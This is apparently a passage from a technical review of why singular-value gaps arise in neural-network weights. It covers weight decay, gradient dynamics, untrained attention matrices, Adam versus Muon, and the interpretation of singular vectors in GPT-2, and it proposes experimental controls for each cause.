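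The terms with G no longer cancel exactly under AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Kobayashi and colleagues show that AdamW can still end at the same solutions, but their argument requires gradients much smaller than a stabilising constant, which was 10⁻⁸ in their language models. Gradients in real training are usually larger than that, so the claim that AdamW reaches these solutions in practice depends on experiments.

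### Five evenly spaced targets

In the paper's worked example, two 5 × 5 matrices A and B learn to reproduce a diagonal matrix D with entries 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The loss is

½‖ABᵀ − D‖² + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Once the factors are balanced, each singular value s of the product can be treated separately. For a target d, the best s minimises ½(s − d)² + λs. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = d − λ, or s = 0 if d is smaller than λ. For a single matrix with the same decay, the best value minimises ½(s − d)² + ½λs², which gives d/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.4 the results are:

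| Target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The single matrix keeps its full rank, and the ratios between its singular values don't change. The product drops to rank 3, although its factors were large enough to reproduce all five targets.

Stronger weight decay removes more directions, starting with the weakest in the data. With λ = 0.1 all five would survive, and with λ = 0.7 only the two largest would. The task had five evenly spaced parts and no gap, but a researcher who saw only the trained product would find three directions and might infer that the task was three-dimensional. The researcher would still be right that those three were the strongest directions in the data.

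The example is much simpler than a transformer. It has no nonlinear function, and its inputs vary equally in all directions. But it shows that a problem can have a low-rank solution without being low-rank itself.

The effect is stronger in a deep linear network, which multiplies L matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Kobayashi and colleagues show that when neighbouring factors are balanced, the average of their squared norms equals the sum of s^(2/L) over the product's singular values s. With three matrices, each term is s^(2/3), whose slope grows without limit as s approaches zero, so a singular value that becomes small enough will collapse to zero, however large its target is. Wang and Jacot found in 2023 that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent strengthens the bias towards low rank in these networks, which can jump from high rank to low rank but not back. Feed-forward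 layers in transformers have a nonlinear function between their two matrices, so these results don't directly apply to them.

### Small language models

Kobayashi and colleagues first tested their theory on a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They gave it 20 pairs of tokens, then repeated one of those tokens, and trained it to predict that token's partner. With stronger weight decay on the attention layers, both attention products had lower rank and their factors became balanced sooner, even though the optimiser was AdamW.

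They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, setting the decay separately for attention and feed-forward layers. As attention decay rose from 0 to 0.25, the pseudo rank (based on the 95% count) of both products fell. Even a decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3 and Llama 2, lowered the rank noticeably. Vision transformers showed a similar pattern.

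The effect on the models' predictions was much smaller. The table gives part of the results as perplexity, where lower is better.

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Within each row, the models differ only in attention decay and predict text almost equally well, so the lower rank is unlikely to be a by-product of learning the task better. The number of directions in an attention product also isn't a fixed property of language, since a different decay would have given a different number at nearly the same perplexity.

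According to the paper, low-rank attention can damage language models, but the damage was slight in these experiments. Raising attention decay from 0.1 to 0.25 increased perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12. An attention decay of 0.1 gave the best result at every feed-forward setting.

### What the Llama 2 weights show

Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for signs of the mechanism in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by checking whether the factors were balanced. The rows of the query and key matrices mostly had matching norms, and in almost every head the sum of the product's singular values was close to its upper bound, ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). They didn't measure how far decay had lowered the model's rank, which would have required a second model trained without decay.

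This agrees with the theory, but an untrained model could give a similar result. For two random factors with Llama 2's dimensions, 4,096 by 128, and equal variances, random-matrix theory predicts that the sum of their product's singular values is already about 99% of the upper bound. The equation for the imbalance also implies that balanced factors stay balanced under plain gradient descent without decay. The match therefore shows that decay on Llama 2's factors would act much like a penalty on the singular values, but it doesn't show that decay removed many directions.

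### The same decay in a larger model

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which they trained on 30 billion tokens at 11 levels of weight decay from 0 to 1. Rank again fell as decay rose. But at 0.1 the query-key products were still close to full rank, and their rank fell by roughly half only at a decay of 1.0. Each head has 128 dimensions, so dozens of directions remained even then.

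The products of the value and attention-output matrices stayed close to full rank even at a weight decay of 1.0. In smaller models with a Llama 2 design, their rank hardly changed up to 1.0 but collapsed at higher values, where performance also dropped sharply. The theory applies equally to both kinds of product, so something else must explain the difference between them, perhaps how many directions each one needs.

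Differences in training set-up explain the two studies' disagreement about a decay of 0.1 better than the measure of rank does, because Han and colleagues used the same pseudo rank. Total shrinkage depends on the number of updates and the learning rate as well as the decay setting. The last two rows show estimates, based on the published settings, of how much of an initial weight would remain if only decay acted on it.

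| | Kobayashi and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 125 million | 1.5 billion |
| Tokens per update | about 97,000 | about 2.1 million |
| Updates | about 103,000 | about 14,300 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Initial weight left at decay 0.1 | 0.4% | 73% |
| Initial weight left at decay 1.0 | not tested | 4% |

With a decay of 0.1, the smaller models would have lost almost all of their random starting weights, while the larger ones would have kept about three quarters. The product of two random matrices uses all of a head's directions fairly evenly, so it isn't surprising that the larger models stayed near full rank. Even a decay of 1.0 shrank the larger models' weights less in total than a decay of 0.1 shrank the smaller models' weights.

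Total shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, though. Han and colleagues also studied models trained on 210 billion tokens. At a decay of 0.1, these generally had lower rank than the models trained on 30 billion, as expected. But the public OLMo 2 model of about the same size trained for far longer and still has nearly full-rank attention products. Han and colleagues suggest the learning-rate schedule is responsible. The 210-billion-token models kept a constant rate for much of training, while the others lowered it gradually.

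More text might also make additional directions strong enough to survive, as the larger targets did in the five-target example. OLMo 2 rotates and normalises its queries and keys, so the theorem about products doesn't apply exactly.

Lower-rank models often performed better in this study. Among the models trained on 30 billion tokens, validation loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.6, and performance after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks was best at 1.0. Han and colleagues conjecture that lower-rank attention keeps a model from fitting noise in its training text. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since weight decay also changes many other things about a model.

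### Query matrices in grokking experiments

Decay produced a much larger gap in a small model trained on a task called Dyck in Yongzhong Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026). The model reads a string of opening and closing parentheses and predicts how many are open at each point. It has two layers and about 150,000 parameters, and was trained on only 50 strings, so it could easily memorise them. Xu trained it three times with a decay of 1 and three times without decay. Xu made the same comparison using a model with about 1.5 million parameters on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

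The table shows the difference between the first two singular values of a query matrix.

| | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck | rises from 0.03 to as much as 1.89 | stays between 0.03 and 0.14 |
| SCAN | rises from 0.03 to between 0.19 and 0.62 | stays between 0.003 and 0.033 |
| Runs that generalised | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

At the start of Dyck training, the three largest singular values of the query matrix were about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps with weight decay, the largest singular value in one run was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001, so the matrix was effectively rank one.

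The gap widened mostly after the models had generalised. The Dyck models reached 95% test accuracy between steps 600 and 1,400, when the gap was still small. The learning rate was 0.001, so decay removed a thousandth of each weight at every step. Under decay alone, a weight would keep 37% of its value after 1,000 steps but only about two billionths after 20,000. The directions that the task didn't need had not had time to fade when the models generalised. Xu likewise concludes that one direction dominates because decay continues, not because generalisation requires it.

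The surviving direction may not matter much either. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, a later paper on the same task, Xu (2026) found that all four heads in the first layer of the generalising model attend almost equally to every earlier token. This averages the tokens, which gives the proportion of opening parentheses, and the model can work out the depth from that proportion if it also knows the position. A head can attend equally to all tokens without using its query-key product, because scores of zero give equal attention. The rank-one query matrix was in this layer, so its very large gap may mean that the model no longer needs to choose which tokens to attend to, rather than that it has found one important feature.

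### A different order in modular arithmetic

The order of events was different in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, where Xu trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic with a weight decay of 1. The two largest singular values of the query matrix moved closer together and then apart, all before the network generalised. In one run on addition, they were nearly equal at step 1,700, one had become dominant by step 2,800, and test accuracy passed 90% at about step 3,100. Xu reports the same order in all 12 successful runs, which covered four operations.

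Xu proposes that the leading directions are unstable while their singular values are nearly equal, and that generalisation comes once one of them dominates. Near-ties do let singular vectors rotate freely, but the evidence for the rest of the explanation is weaker than the consistent order suggests. The smallest gap was between 0.002 and 0.02 and then grew by a factor of 15 to 25, which puts the final gap between 0.03 and 0.5. The low end of that range is no larger than the gap in the untrained Dyck matrix, which has the same dimensions. The smallest gap among many snapshots will also tend to be small by chance, so one would need to know how small it gets in runs without decay.

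The gap opened before generalisation in modular arithmetic but after it in Dyck and SCAN, so it doesn't predict generalisation in every task.

Some of Xu's stronger counts come from a different matrix, whose rows are the most recent changes to the weights. Its spectrum therefore describes how the weights are changing, not the weights themselves. In modular arithmetic, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues from this matrix shrank before generalisation in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average, but in only one of the 12 runs without it. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports that, across several tasks combined, changes in the gap preceded generalisation in 24 of 24 runs with decay and one of 24 without. The paper on modular arithmetic cites its 12-out-of-12 result to support its analysis of the weight matrices, but the result concerns the updates.

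Decay also affects the principal components of a whole training run. In the modular arithmetic experiments, the first component accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance of the attention weights' path, far more than in Xu's random-walk baseline. But decay alone would move the weights in a straight line towards zero, so the first component would account for all the variance. With these settings, decay would remove about 95% of the initial weights by step 3,000. A fair null model should therefore combine the random walk with the same decay. Otherwise, one can't tell how much of the concentration comes from learning and how much from the decay of the initial weights.

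### Separating decay from learning

In all of Xu's comparisons, the runs with weight decay generalised and the runs without it almost never did. A difference between their spectra could therefore come from decay itself or from the solution that the successful networks learned.

Only one control run, in modular arithmetic, generalised without weight decay, at around step 41,700. It was also the only control in which the gap between update eigenvalues declined. This suggests that the decline accompanies generalisation even without weight decay, though a single run can't establish it.

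To separate the two causes, one needs networks that have decay but don't generalise, and networks that generalise without decay:

- **Decay without generalisation.** Researchers could train networks with the same decay on random labels, or on a rule that the network never learns. Xu already has suitable networks. Two of the arithmetic rules, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never led to more than 78% test accuracy, even with decay. If their query matrices developed the same gaps as those of the successful networks, decay would be the likely cause.
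- **Generalisation without decay.** With enough training examples, a network may generalise without any decay. If it still developed a gap, decay would not be necessary for one.
- **Decay on selected matrices.** Researchers could keep decay everywhere except in the query and key matrices, and compare networks that reach the same test accuracy. Kobayashi and colleagues came close to this by changing the decay only in attention layers.

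One of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers provides a little evidence on the first combination. It kept a high rank and never grokked, even though it had the same weight decay as the ones that did. But the rank was measured on an up-projection matrix, which the theory about matrix products doesn't cover.

Another option is to change the decay after a network has generalised and then continue training, as Xu did with Dyck. The table shows the results for four levels of decay, including the original level of 1.

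| Decay after generalising | Test accuracy | Linear probe R² | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 0.99 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.90 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.71 | 14.3 |

All four models still solved the task, so the differences between them can't be due to some models failing to learn it. The model didn't need continued decay to keep its solution. Tracking the singular values of the query matrix in these four runs would be a good way to test whether decay keeps the gap open after learning.

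### Removing the leading update direction

Xu also split each update into a gradient component and a weight decay component. Before the models generalised, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement along the leading update direction in Dyck and 89% in SCAN. At generalisation, its share fell to 5% in Dyck and 0.2% in SCAN, and decay supplied the rest. In Dyck, the gradient's share rose again to 87% late in training.

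Removing the two leading update directions from the Dyck model's attention weights lowered accuracy by about 58 percentage points, while removing two random directions had no measurable effect. But small movements along the leading direction barely changed the model's outputs. Xu sees this as a paradox and concludes that the model depends on where the direction points but not on how far the weights move along it.

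A simpler explanation is that the removal deleted much of the attention weights. Decay moves the weights along the weight vector towards zero, so a direction in which decay supplies most of the movement is likely to contain a large part of that vector. Two random directions in the 131,072-dimensional space of attention weights contain only about 0.0015% of the weights' energy on average. As with the ablations of singular values, a fair control would remove the same amount of energy in both cases.

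### Linear and nonlinear probes

The linear probe in the table of continued training tests how well a weighted sum of the coordinates of the model's activations predicts the depth of the parentheses. R² is the share of the variation in depth that the probe explains. In the main runs with weight decay, R² was 0.98 when the model generalised and had fallen to 0.86 late in training.

The activations still contained the information about depth. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 64 units scored 0.99 on the same activations and in all four continued runs, while the linear probe's score ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 depending on the decay. Continued decay had changed how the model represented depth, and a method that can find only linear directions would have missed part of that representation.

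Xu adds that a quadratic probe scored only 0.59 and infers that the new representation is more complicated than a quadratic one. This doesn't follow, because a quadratic probe normally includes all the terms of a linear one and should be able to do at least as well. A lower score suggests that the probe had too many terms and overfitted its training examples.

The activations were also less concentrated in the model that generalised, where the first principal component held 34% of the variance, compared with 81% in the model that only memorised. Yet the generalising model's query matrix had become nearly rank one, while the memorising model's had kept nearly equal singular values. In this case, the weights and the activations would lead to opposite conclusions about which model was lower-dimensional.

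Weight decay can also make information easier to read with a linear probe. Han and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles from their language models' activations. The probes were generally more accurate at every layer in models trained with stronger decay. The tasks, models and amounts of training were all very different from Xu's, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the effect.

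## Other causes of gaps in gradient descent and architecture

A network can develop an eigenvalue gap without weight decay. Gradient descent learns strong directions faster than weak ones, so a large gap can open partway through training and later shrink. Attention matrices can have a gap before any training, because each row sums to one.

### Strong directions grow first

The equations for the factors A and B of a product also describe gradient descent without decay, where dA/dt = GB and dB/dt = GᵀA. Suppose the factors are balanced and the product ABᵀ already has the same singular vectors as its target. Each singular value s then changes independently of the others. If a and b are the sizes of the two factors along one direction, then s = ab and a = b. For a squared-error loss with target d, G has size d − s along that direction, which gives

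ds/dt = (d − s)(a² + b²) = 2s(d − s)

The growth rate contains s itself, so a small singular value grows slowly at first. While s is far below d, it grows exponentially at the rate 2d. If one target is twice another, the stronger singular value grows a hundredfold in the time the weaker one takes to grow tenfold. Starting from s₀, the exact solution is

s(t) = d / (1 + (d/s₀ − 1)e^(−2dt))

The table shows two directions with targets of 1 and 0.5, both starting at 0.001.

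| Time | Target 1 | Target 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.049 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.224 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.428 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.498 | 2.0 |

Someone who stopped this run at time 4 would find a fifteenfold gap between the two singular values and might conclude that the task had only one direction. By time 12, their ratio matches that of the targets. The peak ratio before then depends on the starting weights. It is about 17 here, but would be about 500 if both singular values started at one millionth.

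A single matrix trained from zero on the same targets would have a ratio of 2 throughout, because its singular values follow ds/dt = d − s. With L matrices the equation becomes

ds/dt = L · s^(2 − 2/L) · (d − s)

With three matrices, a small singular value grows in proportion to s^(4/3) instead of s, so weak directions wait even longer.

Saxe and colleagues derived the two-matrix equation in 2014, and Arora and colleagues extended it to deeper linear networks in 2019. In 2023 Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that in simplified transformers with diagonal weight matrices and very small starting weights, the difference between the current and starting weights gains rank step by step. They saw similar behaviour in experiments without those simplifications.

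Ordinary networks start from larger random weights, and their layers aren't aligned in the way the theory assumes. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values of an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. The largest singular values grew disproportionately in all four, and effective rank generally fell. This is compatible with a rank that rises step by step, because a random matrix starts with a high effective rank, which falls as a few values outgrow the rest, even while the learned change is gaining directions.

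Yunis also ran a grokking experiment with 90% of the data and no weight decay. Effective rank still fell as the network generalised, so the fall doesn't require weight decay.

### Outliers leaving the random bulk

For each example, a step of gradient descent adds to a layer's weights a rank-one matrix built from the layer's input and the error signal at its output. Contributions that point the same way accumulate. By Martin and Mahoney's threshold, the accumulated change in a square matrix with 1,024 rows becomes an outlier only when its size exceeds about 32 times the standard deviation of the random entries. If each step adds 0.1 standard deviations in a fixed direction, the outlier appears at about step 320. Before then the spectrum shows no gap, even though the network is learning. Doubling the learning rate would halve the number of steps. With the original updates, a matrix with 4,096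 rows would need 640 steps.

This calculation treats the updates as independent of the starting weights, which they aren't. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) accounted for this dependence in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, deriving where the outliers appear and when the first one leaves the bulk. In their deep linear networks, as many outliers emerged as there were outputs.

The effect of width depends on how the weights and updates are scaled. Under a scheme called µP, which keeps the amount of feature learning similar across widths, outliers separated from the bulk at similar times in narrow and wide linear networks. Under another common scheme, the NTK parameterisation, the timing depended strongly on width. Two networks of the same kind, trained on the same task for equally long, could therefore differ in whether they have a gap only because their widths differ.

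Lauditi and colleagues show that the learning rate affects a related quantity, the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. This matrix describes how a training step on one example changes the outputs for others. The eigenvalue grew faster at higher learning rates, until training reached the limit of stability.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A few outliers separated from the bulk, which otherwise hardly changed, and the outliers behaved similarly in networks with 256 and 2,048 channels.

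GPT-style language models didn't fit this pattern. After training on 4 billion tokens, the whole bulk had changed shape, and a small set of outliers couldn't describe the difference. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that this is because language models have so many outputs. Each has one for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, far more than the 768 dimensions of one of their models, so training may add too many directions for them to appear as separate outliers. A simplified linear network with many outputs showed the same kind of change after one training step, though they haven't extended that analysis to a full training run. Their explanation would explain why the surveys of trained weights found that a clean bulk with a few outliers was more typical of small image classifiers than of language models.

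### Training on true and random labels

Random labels remove the relationship the network is supposed to learn but keep the inputs, architecture and training rule the same. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers can memorise such labels perfectly. Yunis repeated the experiment with a feed-forward network, a convolutional image classifier and a recurrent speech network, but no transformer, and compared their spectra.

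The feed-forward network fitted both sets of labels without error. Its middle layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. The other two networks showed the same pattern, although the speech network didn't fit the random labels perfectly. Yunis defines effective rank as the entropy, whereas Roy and Vetterli exponentiate the entropy, so the values of the two measures aren't comparable.

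Yunis also measured whether neighbouring layers were aligned. If uⱼ is the jth output direction of one layer and vⱼ′ is the jth input direction of the next, their alignment is

|⟨uⱼ, vⱼ′⟩|

which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Alignment affects how gaps combine. If two linear layers each have a threefold gap after the first singular value and are perfectly aligned, their product has a ninefold gap. If the first layer's strongest output falls on a weak input direction of the second, the product may have a smaller gap or none. A nonlinear function between the layers complicates this, so alignment of the weights is only a rough guide to how signals pass through.

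The leading directions of the middle layers became and stayed aligned when the labels were true, even without weight decay. With random labels, they aligned early in training but later lost that alignment. The difference was weaker in the convolutional and speech networks. Someone looking only at an early checkpoint could therefore mistake memorisation for learning real structure.

If a network fits random labels and reaches the same low rank as one trained on real labels, its low rank can't come from the relationship between inputs and labels, because there is none. It must come from the inputs, the architecture or the training procedure, and the same might be true of the network trained on real labels. This comparison requires checking that the network fitted the random labels, since a network could have a low rank just because it learned almost nothing.

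Yunis found the opposite, which is good evidence that the true labels contributed to the low rank. Part of the difference could still come from optimisation, because random labels take longer to fit and may require larger changes to the weights. The contrast also depends on the network and the measure. For example, when Mehendale and Chopra judged a feed-forward network for modular addition by its outputs, it needed at least as many directions for the real task as for random labels.

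*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) limited the rank by penalising the sum of the singular values, and measured how much the network memorised when between 10% and 60% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. On handwritten digits with 60% random labels, accuracy was 17.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary weight decay, and the network memorised fewer of the wrong labels. Applying the same penalty to the changes made in fine-tuning BERT improved accuracy by at most 4.6 points. Memorising arbitrary labels apparently tends to need more directions than learning a regular pattern, so a low rank after successful training on random labels would be surprising.

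### The gap in an untrained attention matrix

A head's attention matrix, which is different from its query-key product, has one row and one column per token. Each row lists how much one token attends to every token. Softmax makes the entries positive and each row sum to one. Multiplying the matrix by a vector of ones therefore returns the same vector, so 1 is always an eigenvalue. No other eigenvalue can be larger in absolute value, because multiplying a vector by the matrix only takes weighted averages of the vector's entries.

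Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, worked out the rest of the spectrum for an untrained head. They assume that the token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. As the number of tokens T grows, the largest singular value approaches 1 and the second shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The reason becomes clear when one splits the attention matrix into two parts:

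A = (1/T)·J + A⊥

J is a matrix of ones, so the term (1/T)·J describes a head that attends equally to every token. Its only nonzero singular value is 1. A⊥ contains random deviations from equal attention. If the attention weights have a standard deviation of σ times their mean, each entry of A⊥ has a standard deviation of σ/T, and random-matrix theory gives a largest singular value of about

2√T · σ/T = 2σ/√T

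For 1,024 tokens and weights whose standard deviation equals their mean, this is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the leading singular value is 16 times the next one even though the head has learned nothing.

Despite the sixteenfold gap, this matrix isn't close to rank one. The squared singular values of A⊥ add up to about σ², which is 1 in this example, so the 1,023 small directions together have about as much energy as the leading one, and a rank-one approximation would miss about half the total.

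The gap carries over to the head's outputs. Nait Saada and colleagues prove that the stable rank of XXᵀ, where X contains the output vectors, falls to 1 as the number of tokens grows, which they call rank collapse in width. Using XXᵀ instead of X makes the collapse look more complete, because the singular values of XXᵀ are the squares of those of X. For 1,024 tokens with 1,024 dimensions each, the stable rank would be about 1.003 for XXᵀ but about 2 for X.

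The leading direction of X corresponds to the average of all the value vectors, which equal attention gives to every token. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average output, which would remove this direction.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a similar change inside the network, replacing A with A⊥. The stable rank of XXᵀ then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The change also limits the growth of gradients. With the gap, the squared size of a value matrix's gradient grows at least as fast as T^(L−1) in a stack of L attention layers with no other components. Removing the gap makes its average grow only in proportion to the vectors' dimension. These rates depend on the scale chosen for the value matrices. Multiplying many random matrices still lowers the rank in deep stacks, so removing the gap slows the collapse with depth but doesn't stop it.

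The researchers also tested untrained encoders from the BERT family on real sentences, whose token vectors are not perpendicular. The gap remained, even when a text had more tokens than the vectors had dimensions. Layer normalisation and residual connections didn't prevent the fall in stable rank in the untrained transformers they tested. Deeper layers developed additional outliers, but removing all of them worked little better than removing only the largest.

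The result applies to untrained heads that can attend to the whole text. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so all entries of the attention matrix above the diagonal are zero and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. If every token attends equally to all the tokens it can see, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is again the smooth spectrum.

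Training can then widen or narrow the gap. If each token attends only to itself, the attention matrix is the identity, which has no gap. If every token attends only to the first one, the matrix has rank one. The eigenvalue of 1 is the same in both cases, but the other eigenvalues distinguish these patterns when compared with those of an untrained head with the same mask and number of tokens.

### Adam and Muon on the same data

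The choice of optimiser also changes the spectrum. Plain gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the directions in which the gradient has large singular values. Muon evens out the gradient's singular values. In the example with targets of 1 and 0.5, it would therefore raise both of the weights' singular values equally until one reached 0.5, and the temporary fifteenfold gap would never appear. Adam and AdamW rescale each weight's update separately, which doesn't make the update's singular values equal.

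In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on the same web text with Muon and with Adam, using ten random starting points. From early in training, the value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices had flatter spectra with Muon. Muon's spectra were also nearly the same for every starting point, whereas Adam's varied considerably. The spectrum of a single model trained with Adam may therefore not be typical for its data and architecture.

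Wang and colleagues link these differences to how often facts occur. In their simplified model of memory, common facts produce larger singular values in the gradient than rare ones. Gradient descent learns the common facts first, whether Adam does depends on the embeddings, and Muon learns all of them at similar rates. When they trained language models on artificial biographies, with some people appearing far more often than others, Muon was much better than Adam at learning about the rare people. A gap can therefore separate common facts from rare ones even when both are the same kind of content.

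In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model with each optimiser. After 5,000 steps, the effective rank of the attention input projection was 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. The entropy of the attention matrices' spectra was on average 0.38 higher with Muon, equivalent to an effective rank about 46% higher. These figures come from one run per optimiser. In smaller experiments with three runs each, the stable rank under AdamW collapsed on text by Shakespeare but not on CIFAR-10 images, so the optimiser's effect also depends on the data or the type of model.

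Most other comparisons also find a higher rank with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found a higher stable rank in query, key and value matrices throughout training. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found the same at most layers of networks trained on 3D shapes. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found a higher effective rank in activations too, averaging 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam in GPT-2, and 6.9 and 1.9 in a small vision transformer.

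Changing Muon gives more direct evidence that the spectrum of the updates shapes the spectrum of the weights. *Muon$^p$* (2026) describes a version that emphasizes dominant directions more in each update. With this version, the effective rank of the weight matrices fell much more sharply than with ordinary Muon, especially early in training.

A flatter spectrum may not be why Muon trains better models. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, tested versions that equalise only the singular values above or below a threshold. The table shows the validation loss (lower is better) of a 12-layer language model trained on 0.8 billion tokens. For the partial versions, it gives the best result among five thresholds.

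| Optimiser | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Muon | 3.280 |
| Muon, only smaller values equalised | 3.309 |
| AdamW, with weight decay | 3.396 |
| AdamW, without weight decay | 3.397 |
| Muon, only larger values equalised | 3.425 |

Equalising only the update's smaller singular values worked nearly as well as full Muon, although those values held at most 13% of the update's energy beforehand. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that Muon lowers the loss by amplifying small directions, while shrinking the largest ones keeps the weight spectrum flat but does little to lower the loss. A gap in the weight spectrum is therefore a poor guide to how well an optimiser has trained a model.

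In these experiments and those of Wang and colleagues, Muon reached a lower loss than Adam after training on the same amount of text, so some of the difference in the spectra could reflect how much the models had learned. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss would separate this from the effect of the optimiser.

### Controls for training and architecture

Each of these causes calls for its own control, and the analysis of the spectrum has to be identical every time:

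- **Untrained networks.** Researchers should initialise the same architecture several times and run it on the same text. A gap that is already present can't be a result of learning. For attention matrices, the texts must also have the same length, because the gap grows with the number of tokens.
- **Random labels.** The network should train until it fits the random labels as well as the real ones. For a language model, one could replace each token to be predicted with a random draw from the overall token frequencies and leave the input text unchanged. A large language model couldn't memorise so many random targets, so this works best with a small, fixed set of texts. A gap that survives doesn't depend on the relationship between a text and its next token, though it may still depend on token frequency.
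- **A different optimiser.** Training with both Adam and Muon, from several starting points, shows whether the number of leading directions is stable. If Adam gives ten directions and Muon gives forty at the same loss, neither number describes the task alone.
- **Several checkpoints.** A gap that opens and then closes may only separate the directions that the network learned early from those it learned later. Researchers should continue training well beyond the point where the loss seems to level off, since a weak direction can stay almost invisible for a long time before it grows.

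## Whether the leading directions have a meaning

Even if a gap survives all these controls and ablations show that the network depends on the directions before it, it still isn't clear what the directions represent. Researchers usually interpret a direction by looking for a description that fits the words or texts that go with it. People can find such a description for almost any list of examples, so this step needs controls too.

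### Word lists from singular vectors

In 2022 Millidge and Black found a simple way to turn singular vectors of GPT-2's weights into words. The product of a head's value and attention-output matrices writes to the residual stream. Multiplying one of its output directions by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are then listed. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, the lists were about writing, recording, newspapers and social media. In another head, one direction had words about fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black also prompted GPT-3 to name what the words in each list had in common, and its answers gave a plausible theme for roughly 70 to 80% of the leading directions in the feed-forward matrices.

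Millidge and Black applied the same method to random matrices as a baseline, and the resulting lists had no theme, so the unembedding doesn't make every direction look meaningful. But this doesn't show that singular vectors are the right directions within a head. A more informative baseline would be random directions from the head's own output subspace. Millidge and Black noticed that a head often covers one broad subject, and when it does, those random directions might also give coherent lists.

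The first singular vector was usually the least interesting because it corresponded mainly to the most common or rarest tokens. A gap after the first singular value would therefore have reflected word frequency. The method also failed on query-key products, where GPT-2 has its clearest gaps.

The singular vectors of a table counting how often each word occurs in each document also produce themed word lists, without a neural network. Those lists reflect which words tend to occur together, so a coherent list isn't evidence of a computation either.

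*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) extends the approach by treating the two singular vectors for each singular value as a pair, in which one detects a pattern in the input and the other determines what the matrix outputs in response. The paper then estimates how much each pair contributes to GPT-2's predictions. This is much faster than training a separate network to find features, but the speed is not evidence that each pair corresponds to one feature.

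### Tracing signals between attention heads

Singular vectors have done better in attention when researchers used them to trace particular decisions. Let x and y be the residual-stream vectors of two tokens. Apart from a constant, the score that determines how much the first token attends to the second is

Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

where σₖ, uₖ and vₖ are the singular values and vectors of the query-key product. Each term is a separate channel, which contributes only if x has a component along uₖ and y has one along vₖ.

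Franco (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that the signals between GPT-2's heads often use only a few of these channels. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a method for finding what causes a head to attend to a token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined it as follows:

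1. Choose a head and two tokens, one of which attends to the other.
2. Split a token's residual-stream vector into the contributions of its embedding and of every earlier head and feed-forward layer.
3. Project each contribution onto each singular vector. Every combination of a contribution and a singular vector is a candidate signal.
4. Remove the candidates that raise the attention weight most, one after another, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

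They applied it to sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Most of the signals used a single singular direction.

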